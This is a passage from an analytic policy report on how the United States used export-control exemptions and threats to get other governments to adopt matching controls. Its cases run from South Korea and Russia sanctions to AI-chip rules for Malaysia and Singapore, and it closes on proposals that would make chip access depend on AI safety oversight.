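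The United States had a practical reason to want other governments to use their own laws, because its foreign direct product rule does not cover manufacturers that use no American tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Announces the Republic of Korea's Partnership on Export Controls for Russia* (2022) explains that many countries developed their aerospace industries without relying on American technology. The governments of those countries can control their own manufacturers' exports. Partner governments also contribute their own investigators.

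### South Korea's twelve days

South Korea imposed no sanctions when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seoul Searching* (2023), Washington and European governments applied little open pressure at the time, asking mainly that Korean companies not take over the business that European companies gave up. Two days before the 2022 invasion, the South Korean prime minister was still stressing the importance of the partnership with Russia. South Korea was not on the first list of exempt countries, and its position changed quickly.

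- 24 February: The government said it would join international sanctions but announced none of its own. It opened a help desk for exporters, and the country's main trade association set up an emergency task force that took complaints from companies.
- 28 February: The government decided to block exports to Russia of strategic items, the goods on its existing control list, and informed the United States. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Korean Government's Decision Regarding Situation in Ukraine* (2022) left open what to do about 57 less advanced items that only the United States controlled.
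- 3 March: The trade ministry passed on the American condition for an exemption, which was that South Korea adopt controls similar to those of the United States and its partners. The trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, flew to Washington from a business trip in Mexico, and American officials agreed to the exemption.
- 4 March: The exemption took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition to the List of Countries Excluded From Certain License Requirements* (2022) gives South Korea's commitment to similar controls as the reason.
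- 8 March: The trade ministry said it would begin adding the 57 items, from a list that the United States had sent, to its own control system.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that observers largely attributed the South Korean government's first trade controls to the shock of being excluded. Korean companies had much to lose, since Samsung led the Russian market for smartphones and televisions. But *Smartphones, cars not subject to US export ban against Russia* (Kim, 2022) describes companies as relieved on 3 March, when the United States confirmed that ordinary consumer goods were not banned. The government still wanted the exemption after this main commercial fear had eased. Domestic critics had called its first response passive, and being left off a list of American partners was embarrassing in itself.

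Governments also gave up little by accepting the condition. In the earlier calculation, a government adopts controls only if access is worth more, after costs, than *A*, what it could get by refusing. The American rule had already reduced *A*, because the maker of a Korean product that depended on American technology could not lawfully sell it to Russia whatever the South Korean government did. For the same reason, *k*, the cost of enforcement, included few lost sales. The reward was also modest. Lee's *Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy Reveals Position on Export Controls* (2022) reported that companies in an exempt South Korea would still need export permits from their own government. The exemption let them apply in Seoul instead of Washington.

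After receiving the exemption, South Korea kept adding to the list of non-strategic items that needed permission for export to Russia and Belarus. The list grew from 57 to 798 items in 2023, and Kim, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Sanctions 2025*, put the total at 1,402 by September 2024. This is some evidence that South Korea did not adopt the controls only on paper, although the expansion may also reflect the views of a president who took office in May 2022 and favoured closer ties with the West. South Korean exports to Russia fell by 36.5 percent in 2022, from $9.98 billion to $6.33 billion, but sanctions on Russian banks and companies' own caution probably explain more of the fall than the export controls do. Much of the trade was in cars and household appliances, which the early controls mostly did not cover.

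The Korean law firm Hwawoo (2026) reported in September that the customs service had added staff to investigate unlicensed exports of strategic items.

### License Exception IEC

Russia could block new controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, so the United States looked for a way to coordinate controls outside the Arrangement. In September 2024 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export quantum computers, some chipmaking tools, metal 3D printers and the technology behind the most advanced transistors, whatever their destination. At the same time it created License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC), which waives the requirement for an item if the destination country has equivalent controls on it.

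The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) lists 26 entries in its eligibility table, as updated on 2 December. The counts below include entries where a country qualified for only part of the item.

| Country | First eligible in 2024 | Entries open by 2 December, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, United Kingdom | 6 September | 26 |
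| Finland | 17 September | 26 |
| Norway | 1 November | 26 |
| Netherlands | 2 December | 26 |
| Germany | 6 September | 16 |
| Japan | 6 September | 14 |
| Denmark | 17 September | 14 |
| Australia, Canada, France | 6 September | 13 |
| New Zealand | 2 December | 13 |
| Slovenia | 2 December | 11 |
| Spain | 6 September | 9 |

Eight countries qualified for the exemption on its first day. Spain had introduced controls of this kind in 2023, and France and Britain had done so in early 2024, so the published exemption cannot have caused them to act, though their governments may have known from private talks that something like it was coming. Finland qualified eleven days after the launch, too soon to have begun work in response. The exemption is more likely to have influenced the three countries that qualified in December, but they too could have been following their own timetables.

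The table also shows that Italy had matched every American control, Spain about a third of them, and most EU members none. Each government had to legislate alone because the EU did not add such items to its common control list until 2025.

South Korea was again missing from the list, but this time it responded more slowly. Asia Economy's *US Quantum Computing and Next-Generation Semiconductor Export Controls* explains that American officials would normally approve licence applications for South Korea anyway, so being off the list meant more paperwork but blocked few goods. The government was also still deciding whether to join controls on chipmaking equipment, which would affect its companies' sales to China. In December 2024 it proposed controls on 21 advanced items, including quantum computers and 3D printing, and they took effect in February 2025. In 2022 it had acted within two weeks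 because it faced a likely refusal of licences and public embarrassment. This time the consequences were milder, and controls followed after almost six months. The ministry linked them to discussions in the regimes and to what many other countries had already done.

### Japan and the Netherlands

In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands could have taken over some of this business. ASML is also the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on chips. The United States therefore needed help from the Japanese and Dutch governments, which agreed in January 2023, after months of talks, to introduce their own controls. Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and covered 23 kinds of equipment. The Dutch controls took effect that September.

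None of the three governments published the terms, so it isn't clear what the United States promised in return. But ASML clearly lost business because of the Dutch controls. The company announced in January 2024 that the government had partly revoked its licence to ship some machines to China, which had bought more than a quarter of the systems ASML sold in 2023. By blocking some of its leading exporter's sales to a major customer, the Dutch government reached the fifth step of adoption. This is some of the strongest evidence of influence in any of the cases, because the sales worried the United States more than they threatened the Netherlands. The Dutch government has also said that the controls protect its own security.

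In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring export licences for two older models of ASML lithography machine that the United States had brought under its own licensing a year earlier. ASML then had to apply in The Hague instead of Washington. South Korea had wanted the same arrangement for its companies in 2022.

The Commerce Department then extended its power over foreign equipment in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which took effect on 2 December. New foreign direct product rules covered foreign-made machines bound for China or for listed chip factories if the machines were made with American technology or contained chips that could not have been made without it. More than thirty countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, were exempt. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore,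 Malaysia and Israel were not, although all make chipmaking equipment or parts.

This list was less closely tied to matching controls than License Exception IEC, since it included many European countries that make little of this equipment and had few controls of their own on it. Japan and the Netherlands had received a threat as well as a reward. During 2024, American officials reportedly warned both governments that they might apply the foreign direct product rule to Japanese and Dutch companies if the two countries did not tighten their controls further. Both governments could bargain because the United States could not replace Japanese and Dutch machines. South Korea and Taiwan were also indispensable, but mainly for chips.

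### Re-exports to Russia

After February 2022, much of the Western technology that reached Russia came through countries that the United States did not expect to adopt matching controls. Kazakhstan is in a customs union with Russia, so goods cross their border with few checks. Turkey refused to join the sanctions, and Dubai is a trading hub. These governments faced the threat of American penalties but had no realistic prospect of an exemption.

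Trade through Kazakhstan, the UAE and Turkey rose sharply at first. Kazakhstan's exports of advanced chips to Russia went from about $12,000 in 2021 to $3.7 million in 2022. The UAE's exports of electronic parts to Russia grew roughly sevenfold that year. In the first nine months of 2023, Turkey reported about $158 million in exports to Russia and five former Soviet countries of goods that the United States considered vital to Russian weapons, three times the figure for the same months of 2022.

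The governments responded with partial measures. In March 2023 Turkey stopped sanctioned goods from passing through its territory to Russia, but its own exports continued to grow. In April Kazakhstan introduced an online system to track goods entering and leaving the country. The UAE did not join the sanctions and said it already had controls on dual-use goods.

In December 2023 President Biden ordered the Treasury to penalise foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. These were secondary sanctions, which punish outsiders for dealing with the main target. Losing access to the American financial system would cost a bank far more than it could earn on Russian trade. Turkish banks began to delay or refuse payments, and Turkey's total exports to Russia fell by about a third in early 2024 from a year earlier. The threat reduced trade within weeks, but there was not much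 sign of stronger licensing. Banks also blocked payments for goods that nobody had banned, which a functioning licensing office would have allowed.

Before the war, *Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences* (Peterson, 2021) examined whether countries cut their dual-use exports to states under American sanctions. Peterson distinguished these two routes, noting that sanctions might lead governments to enforce their export controls, or lead companies to avoid trade that had become riskier and more expensive. Peterson matched dual-use goods to customs codes to follow them between pairs of countries after the Cold War, and measured sanctions by both country programmes and the yearly number of people and organisations on the American blacklist. Third countries exported fewer dual-use goods to the target when the sanctions concerned matters such as nuclear weapons,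 terrorism or armed aggression.

This supports the idea that a threat can change the behaviour of countries it does not name. But the association has other possible explanations. A country under sanctions may be poorer and buy less of everything, and customs codes cover many goods that no government controls. Trade figures also do not show whether governments enforced the controls or companies were being cautious. The surge to Russia in 2022 shows that demand from a rich buyer with few other suppliers can outweigh the threat for a time, because profits rise for anyone still willing to sell.

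### Who could match the controls quickly

The published lists mostly support the view that only countries with working licensing offices and a shared aim adopted equivalent controls quickly. All fourteen foreign countries that qualified for License Exception IEC belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement and already had control lists and officials who could add to them. South Korea could block strategic items within four days because it already had a list of them. No country built a licensing system from scratch to win either exemption.

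The Russia list includes a few exceptions, such as Cyprus, which is outside Wassenaar but could rely on EU law, and Liechtenstein, which could rely on the Swiss customs system. Small states can save years of work by joining a neighbour's system. Some countries also seemed to adopt controls faster than they did, because the department accepted commitments before countries had carried them out.

Having a licensing office did not by itself lead a country to adopt the controls on Russia. Turkey, which belongs to all four multilateral export control regimes, declined to adopt them. Singapore belongs to none of the regimes, but in March 2022 it restricted exports of electronics and other strategic goods to Russia. It did so without receiving an American exemption, and its government said it was defending the principle that large countries may not invade small ones.

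South Korea is the best evidence that an exemption can help create a shared aim. Its licensing system was similar in 2014 and 2022, but exclusion from the list of exempt countries threatened its companies only in 2022. The comparison is imperfect because Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was far larger than the 2014 one, and South Korea's allies, including Japan, were united this time. The exclusion probably determined how quickly South Korea acted and how closely it copied American controls, but the wider reaction to the war made some sanctions likely anyway.

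The UAE qualified for wider exemptions only in July 2026, nineteen years after its first export control law. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) credits its commitment to effective export controls, but also cites its military partnership with the United States, its help against Iran and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the American economy. The controls may therefore have been more a justification for the decision than its cause. The most valuable new exemption covers the Emirati government and companies that the Commerce Department approves individually, partly on their compliance records, so American officials were not yet relying on the country's export controls to exempt every buyer there.

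## AI chips and the conditions set for foreign governments, 2025 and 2026

The UAE bargained with the United States over AI chips, the processors that train and run AI systems, for more than a year before it obtained its wider exemptions in July 2026. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced chips. The United States has required licences for their sale to China since October 2022, and to a wider group of countries, including the Gulf states, since October 2023. Most other countries could still buy the chips freely, and some Chinese companies bought them in those countries through foreign subsidiaries.

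The United States tried to close this gap several times in less than two years. The Biden administration issued a worldwide rule, which the Trump administration dropped before companies had to comply. The Trump administration then made separate deals with Gulf governments, and in November 2026 it singled out five countries for tighter control.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The first attempt was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department published it on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with broad exceptions for some countries and narrow ones for others. Commentators described this as a three-tier system.

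- **First tier:** the United States and 18 partners, namely ten EU members, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain rules.
- **Second tier:** most of the world, including India, Israel, Malaysia, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the UAE. Each country had a quota.
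- **Third tier:** countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, and also Macau. The department would normally refuse a licence.

The bureau gave two reasons for its choice of first-tier countries. Their governments had taken measures to prevent diversion (the forwarding of goods to a forbidden buyer), and their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served interests shared with the United States. A country can meet the first condition by improving its export controls, but the second depends mostly on its alliances. Poland and Austria were in the second tier, although they applied the same EU regulation on dual-use exports as Germany, which was in the first.

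The rule measured quotas in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI companies used in 2023 and 2024, has a TPP of about 15,800. Dividing the rule's limits by that figure shows what a second-tier country could buy:

| Route for a second-tier country | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100 chips |
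|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| The country's quota for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same quota, doubled for a government that gave assurances | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, by 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The third row set the access condition for governments, which could have their quotas raised by up to 100 percent if they committed to protecting the chips in line with American national security interests. The department would then add each country that did so to a published list. The bureau did not specify what the commitment had to contain, so each government would have had to find out by negotiating.

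The condition in the fourth row applied to companies. A company that owned its chips could apply to become a "national validated end user". An approved company's chips did not count towards the country's quota, and several such companies could operate in the same country. A government could gain up to 50,000 extra H100s by signing, while one approved company could bring in 320,000. A second-tier government that wanted more computing power would therefore have done better to help a local company apply than to reform its own export controls.

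To earn this status, a company had to undergo a review by several American agencies, agree to follow security guidelines for its data centres and disclose its dealings with Chinese government and military organisations. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed approval. Large cloud companies based in the first tier could apply for a single approval covering data centres in most of the world, but they could place no more than a quarter of their AI computing power outside the first tier and no more than 7 percent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

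The rule also controlled the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, of the most advanced models whose developers keep them private. The bureau aimed to keep the largest groups of chips and the most capable models in places where it thought theft and diversion were unlikely. It set the limits for approved companies about a year behind what it expected the leading developers to need.

### Non-enforcement and the Gulf deals

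Companies had until 15 May 2025 to start complying, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the decision followed protests from industry and from American partners and allies. It left governments that had planned to offer assurances in return for a larger quota with no agreement to sign, while those that had done nothing could again buy chips on the old terms.

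The Diffusion Rule stayed on the books for another eighteen months, and exporters were unsure which parts still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, restated that sales to any company headquartered in China needed a licence, wherever the company was located, a requirement dating from November 2023. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, warned clients that the pause in enforcement was narrower than some might have assumed.

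The administration meanwhile negotiated with individual governments. During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and American companies would largely use. In return, the UAE committed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, with strong protection against diversion. The press reported that the UAE could receive up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with about a fifth going to G42.

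Deliveries were slower, and the terms for each company stricter, than those announcements suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. G42 had already been removing Chinese equipment from its systems, a process linked to Microsoft's 2024 investment in the company.

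Only one of the UAE's two commitments concerned institutions, and it was much harder to check than the other, because outsiders can count dollars and data centres more easily than refused re-exports. Investment can also take the place of controls, because a supplier that values the applicant's money has a reason to overlook weak enforcement. This lowers *p*, the chance of losing access for paper adoption. The UAE had an export control system and had closed companies that traded with Iran, but so had other countries that could not offer investment on this scale.

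In March 2026 the administration seemed to be considering making this approach a general rule. Press reports described a draft that would allow the largest sales, of 200,000 chips or more, only if the buyer's country invested in American data centres or gave security guarantees. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft the same month.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed US policy on selling some chips to China, so that officials would consider applications individually instead of normally refusing them. This made it harder for Southeast Asian governments to defend turning away business in order to keep such chips out of China.

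### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and replaced it with two new controls. According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. Foreign governments usually discuss export controls with the Commerce Department, which runs the licensing, so they could no longer be sure who would decide requests for better terms.

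The first control closes a gap in the rules on remote access, in which a company rents time on a chip over the internet instead of importing it. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces the gap to a 2009 opinion in which the bureau decided that providing computing power this way was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent chips in Malaysia that could not lawfully be exported to China.

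Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster points out that connected data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its customers between sites. The control applies worldwide but excludes systems that recommend products or posts to users. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

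Under the second control, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau thinks the risk of diversion is higher than normal. Sales to companies with an American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company would need one.

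According to the rule's summary, the commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, which could face consequences including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the American export control system. The summary describes no way for a country to get off the list and sets no standard for a listed government to meet.

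The bureau is taking comments on the 2026 list until 19 January 2027 and can amend it at any time, so governments can still ask for changes. But the five listed countries have much less guidance about what would satisfy the United States than countries had under the 2007 proposal for "Destinations of Diversion Concern", which hurried the UAE towards its first export control law. That proposal listed the faults that would put a country in the category, and a country that fixed them could expect to stay out.

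### Malaysia: a permit rule under threat

Malaysia had more at stake than most countries. It had attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), much of it in the southern state of Johor, next to Singapore. It already had a 2010 export control law and a licensing office.

In early July 2025, news reports said that the United States was planning to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. On 14 July, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export high-performance AI chips of American origin or send them through the country. The ministry could act quickly because it used a part of the 2010 act that covers unlisted goods. It said it was still considering whether to add the chips to its regular control list. The timing strongly suggests that the reported US plan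 prompted the rule.

Malaysia's rule covered only American chips, much like Austria's controls on American goods in the 1980s. Malaysia was enforcing American restrictions on American products, and had not decided that AI chips were dangerous in themselves.

The two governments then made broader promises in a trade agreement, which President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Malaysia agreed to cooperate with American export controls, align its own controls with them and stop its companies from supplying what the American rules had blocked. In return, the United States kept its tariff on Malaysian goods at 19 percent and exempted a long list of products. This was a much larger reward than a licence exemption because it affected Malaysian exporters of all kinds.

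In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind these tariffs did not authorise them, which removed the main reason for Malaysia's promises. In March, press reports quoted the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, as calling the agreement void. Anwar was less definite in December, when he told parliament that the terms under discussion for chips were "subject to the existing agreements". The Supreme Court ruling weakened the American threat, unlike the court rulings that had strengthened the EU's demands over personal data.

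### The airport seizure and the missing records

Malaysia kept its permit rule after the tariff ruling. On 5 June 2026, customs officers inspecting the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips, as reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The paperwork described them as "computer components", and investigators believed someone meant to send them on to another Asian country without the required permit. Customs confiscated the servers, worth RM52.9 million (about US$13 million), and summoned a Malaysian company that had handled the shipment.

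This is the best evidence that the permit rule was enforced. The officers stopped the shipment four months after the tariff threat behind the trade agreement had collapsed. Malaysia still had other reasons to act, because the United States could restrict its chip supply at any time, and eventually did. The shipment's value was also small compared with the trade. A headline in The News International put the Nvidia deals of one Singapore company, Megaspeed, at $13 billion, about a thousand times as much, although nobody has shown that most of those chips were diverted.

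In 2025 Malaysia looked into reports that a Chinese company in the country was using servers with Nvidia chips to develop AI, and found no evidence of illicit trade. If the company was only renting the computers, it was probably breaking neither Malaysian nor American export rules, because the bureau did not yet count remote access as an export. The finding is therefore not necessarily a sign of weak enforcement.

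The November rule put Malaysia under much more pressure. *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (The Star, 2026) reported on 18 November that Johari was asking Washington how the licences would work and what data centres could still offer to outside customers. Johari also said data centre operators should comply. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reported the next day that customs and other enforcement agencies would help review past shipments.

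On 1 December, during the review, Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of companies importing Nvidia's advanced chips, because "we don't even know who are importing these chips". The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Malaysia wanted to use the names to track shipments in a public register.

The permit rule covered chips leaving Malaysia and relied on exporters to apply. Officials had no record of the chips that had entered, so they could not notice that some were missing. They could catch a badly disguised shipment at an airport, but they could not visit a data centre and compare its servers with a list. American officials are likely to have better records, because the exporters and the largest buyers report to them.

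At about the same time, the United States put Megaspeed and six affiliated companies in Southeast Asia on its trade blacklist, on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Malaysia told the operators of its 117 approved data centre projects not to do any business with the seven companies, including hosting them or leasing them capacity. The order partly meets the fifth step of adoption, refusing a profitable sale. Malaysia probably gave up little by issuing it, however, because operators that dealt with blacklisted companies would already have been risking their own supply of American chips.

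### Where Anwar drew the line

The same day, Anwar told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made in the country by American companies could be exported only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He would not accept a condition that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets.

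Anwar was talking about chips that leave Malaysian factories, while the November rule is about chips that enter Malaysian data centres. But he applied the same principle as the 2025 permit rule. The United States could set conditions for American companies and products, and Malaysia would help enforce them but would not turn them into general restrictions on Chinese business.

That position is easy to understand, because Malaysia traded heavily with both the United States and China, and Anwar described its friendly relations with all sides as a source of strength. He also needed American investment, including a $15 billion project by Google. Full alignment would have raised *k*, the cost of enforcing controls, by far more than the rule on American chips did, because it would have put Chinese investment at risk. The United States had also stopped offering much in return.

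By 6 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026), Anwar had told two ministers to ask chip manufacturers how the restrictions would affect them, and had said that tens of thousands of workers could be affected. He had also raised the matter with Singapore's prime minister and hoped for a common position among the Southeast Asian countries in ASEAN, to which four of the five listed countries belong. The members might get clearer terms by bargaining together, though the United States could also split them by offering one of them a better deal.

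### Singapore: prosecutions without a new rule

Singapore had stronger institutions and took a different approach. Its government said in early 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but would not let companies use their connection with Singapore to deceive suppliers. That February, prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. The servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, had gone on to Malaysia. According to a Straits Times headline, prosecutors had charged a fourth executive by the time of the Malaysian airport seizure.

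Charging people with fraud let Singapore punish the conduct that worried the United States without adopting American controls. It also served Singapore's own interests, since suppliers would avoid a trading hub where buyers could lie without consequences. But the approach doesn't cover buyers who tell the supplier the truth or are never asked, because they commit no fraud.

Two Singapore ministries responded to the November rule within a day. In a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), they repeated that Singapore does not condone companies using the country to get around other countries' laws, and said they were talking to American officials about "trusted access" for Singapore companies. Singapore asked for access for its companies and did not promise new legislation, which suits a rule based mostly on assessing companies.

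The record of the two countries on AI chips, set against the five steps of adoption, looks like this:

| Step of adoption | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Law | Permit rule since July 2025, under the 2010 act | Existing export control and fraud laws |
| 2. Current control list | Chips at first controlled outside the regular list | Based on the regimes' lists |
| 3. Licensing office | Yes, but without records of who imports chips | Yes |
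| 4. Inspections and prosecutions | One large seizure, review of shipments under way | Four executives charged |
| 5. Refusing profitable sales | In part: ban on dealing with Megaspeed companies | No clear public evidence on chips |

Enforcement did not keep either country off the list. Singapore outscored the UAE for enforcement in Albright and colleagues' index, but in 2026 the United States gave the UAE better terms and Singapore worse ones. The index uses information from before the AI chip trade took off, and a busy hub can still have more smuggling than a quiet country even if its officials are better. The bureau might also cite Malaysia's missing records as proof of its point. Even so, a Malaysian official would find it hard to argue at home that better enforcement leads to better treatment.

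### Conditions on companies and conditions on governments

American policy has increasingly relied on judging companies. The Diffusion Rule offered benefits to both governments and companies, with the larger ones going to companies. The 2026 rule still includes threats against governments, but it grants access according to where a company has its headquarters and who its customers are, neither of which Malaysia can change by passing a law.

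There are good reasons to set conditions on companies rather than governments. A company that wants chips can install cameras, screen its staff and open its books within months. The supplier can also cut off one company without harming a whole country or needing anyone else's consent, whereas suppliers in the nuclear and missile groups found it almost impossible to withdraw access from a state. Conditions on companies also do not depend on an overstretched customs service.

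Blacklists are weak because they identify smugglers by name. A smuggler can register a new company when the old one is listed, as Li Fang Wei did while supplying Iran's missile programme. Local officials are better placed than officials in Washington to visit an address or open a crate, and only the local government can send the police. American prosecutors can act against people within their reach. In August 2025 they charged two Chinese nationals over shipments worth tens of millions of dollars, which had left a company in California and passed through freight companies in Malaysia and Singapore, but they reached that case from the American side.

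Conditions on companies can also leave the local government knowing less. Under the November rule, American companies must report to the United States to keep their exemption. Malaysia ended up asking the United States who was importing computers into Malaysia. If the United States shares the names, they could help Malaysia build a register of importers. If it does not, Malaysian officials will have to collect the information themselves or keep relying on tips.

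### What changing rules do to an applicant's reasons

Building an institution takes years, and the American terms changed every few months. The earlier calculation can show what this does to an applicant. Let *q* be the chance that the supplier's rule still applies by the time the applicant's controls are working. If the rule lapses, assume that every country gets access anyway, as Malaysia did in May 2025. The payoffs become:

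- real adoption pays *B* − *c* − *k*;
- paper adoption pays *B* − *qpB* − *c*, because cheating is only punished if the rule survives;
- refusal pays (1 − *q*)*B*.

Real adoption beats paper adoption only if *qpB* > *k*. With the same invented numbers as before, *B* = 100, *c* = 5 and *k* = 30, and a 50 percent chance of losing access for cheating:

| Chance that the rule lasts (*q*) | Real adoption | Paper adoption | Refusal |
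|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 65 | 45 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 70 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 65 | 80 | 70 |

An applicant should enforce its controls if the rule is stable, but fake them if the chance that the rule lasts falls below 60 percent. This holds even if nobody gets access after the rule ends, because all three payoffs then fall by the same amount and keep their order. An applicant can therefore decide to wait without knowing whether the next rule will be more lenient or stricter.

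Malaysia's record fits this fairly well. It took quick, visible measures: a permit rule under existing powers, an inspection at the airport and an instruction to data centres. It had not built a register of imported chips, which would have taken longer and might have been useless under the next American rule. One country cannot prove the point, however. The ministry may also not have thought of a register, or may have worried that it would put off investors.

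A threat also loses force if it is carried out against a country that complied. Malaysia introduced its permit rule when the United States was reported to be planning restrictions, and the United States imposed them sixteen months later. If American officials thought the rule was a sham, they could have said what Malaysia needed to change. Without such guidance, other governments may conclude that early cooperation will at best delay restrictions. A delay can still be worthwhile, because data centres built in those sixteen months remain.

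The United States had reasons to keep changing its rules. Chips improve quickly, so any limit written in TPP is soon out of date. An older rule had missed remote access, and the Diffusion Rule's fixed quotas to 2027 might have become outdated. But the United States can change the technical limits without changing what it asks of governments. In the 1980s, it and its allies kept revising the list of embargoed goods while asking outside governments for the same five things, including import certificates and checks on buyers. A government could start work on those without knowing which computers would be on next year's list. Malaysia could likewise start work on a chip register if it knew that the United States would still value one in three years.

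## Could conditional access spread AI safety standards?

American conditions on access to AI chips have mainly served to keep China from getting them. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed using the same leverage to make countries regulate dangerous AI systems. Under these proposals, a government would have to build a working system of oversight before it could get chips or its companies could sell AI products abroad. No government has adopted any of these plans, so the case for them has to rest on the older bargains and the current AI trade.

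Four things would have to spread:

- testing of advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon;
- prompt reports of serious incidents to a public authority;
- protection of model weights, since anyone who copies them can run the model;
- a regulator with the power to refuse, for example by blocking a model's release.

The power to refuse is the hardest to spread because using it, like refusing a profitable export, costs money and annoys a powerful company.

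Most countries that have started on this list have done so without binding law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the European Union, as they stood on 30 July 2026. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, which included evaluation and incident reporting. Only 22 percent of the provisions were binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU had a binding rule requiring developers to test their models. Eleven had an official body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's could act on its findings. Many governments have thus reached something close to paper adoption before anyone has offered them a reward.

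### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan. A new International AI Organization would certify countries for the quality of their AI oversight. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. National regulators would deal with the AI companies and the organisation would audit the regulators, which would keep foreign inspectors away from developers' secrets.

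Under one version of the standard, a country would have to license:

1. the training and release of any model that takes more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ operations, with developers describing the project in advance;
2. the companies that train such models, which would have to show that their systems are secure;
3. data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which would have to account for the chips, report customers who train frontier models and turn away unlicensed developers.

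Civil aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees aviation safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration can then keep out the airlines of a country that falls short, and China and the EU have related rules.

Punishing a country takes political effort, so each government hopes that another will do it. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only countries that write the trade restrictions into their own law. Sparing an offender would then take more effort than punishing it. They concede that such an agreement would be harder to start, and that the departure of one large market could lead others to leave.

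### Chips for Peace and its successors

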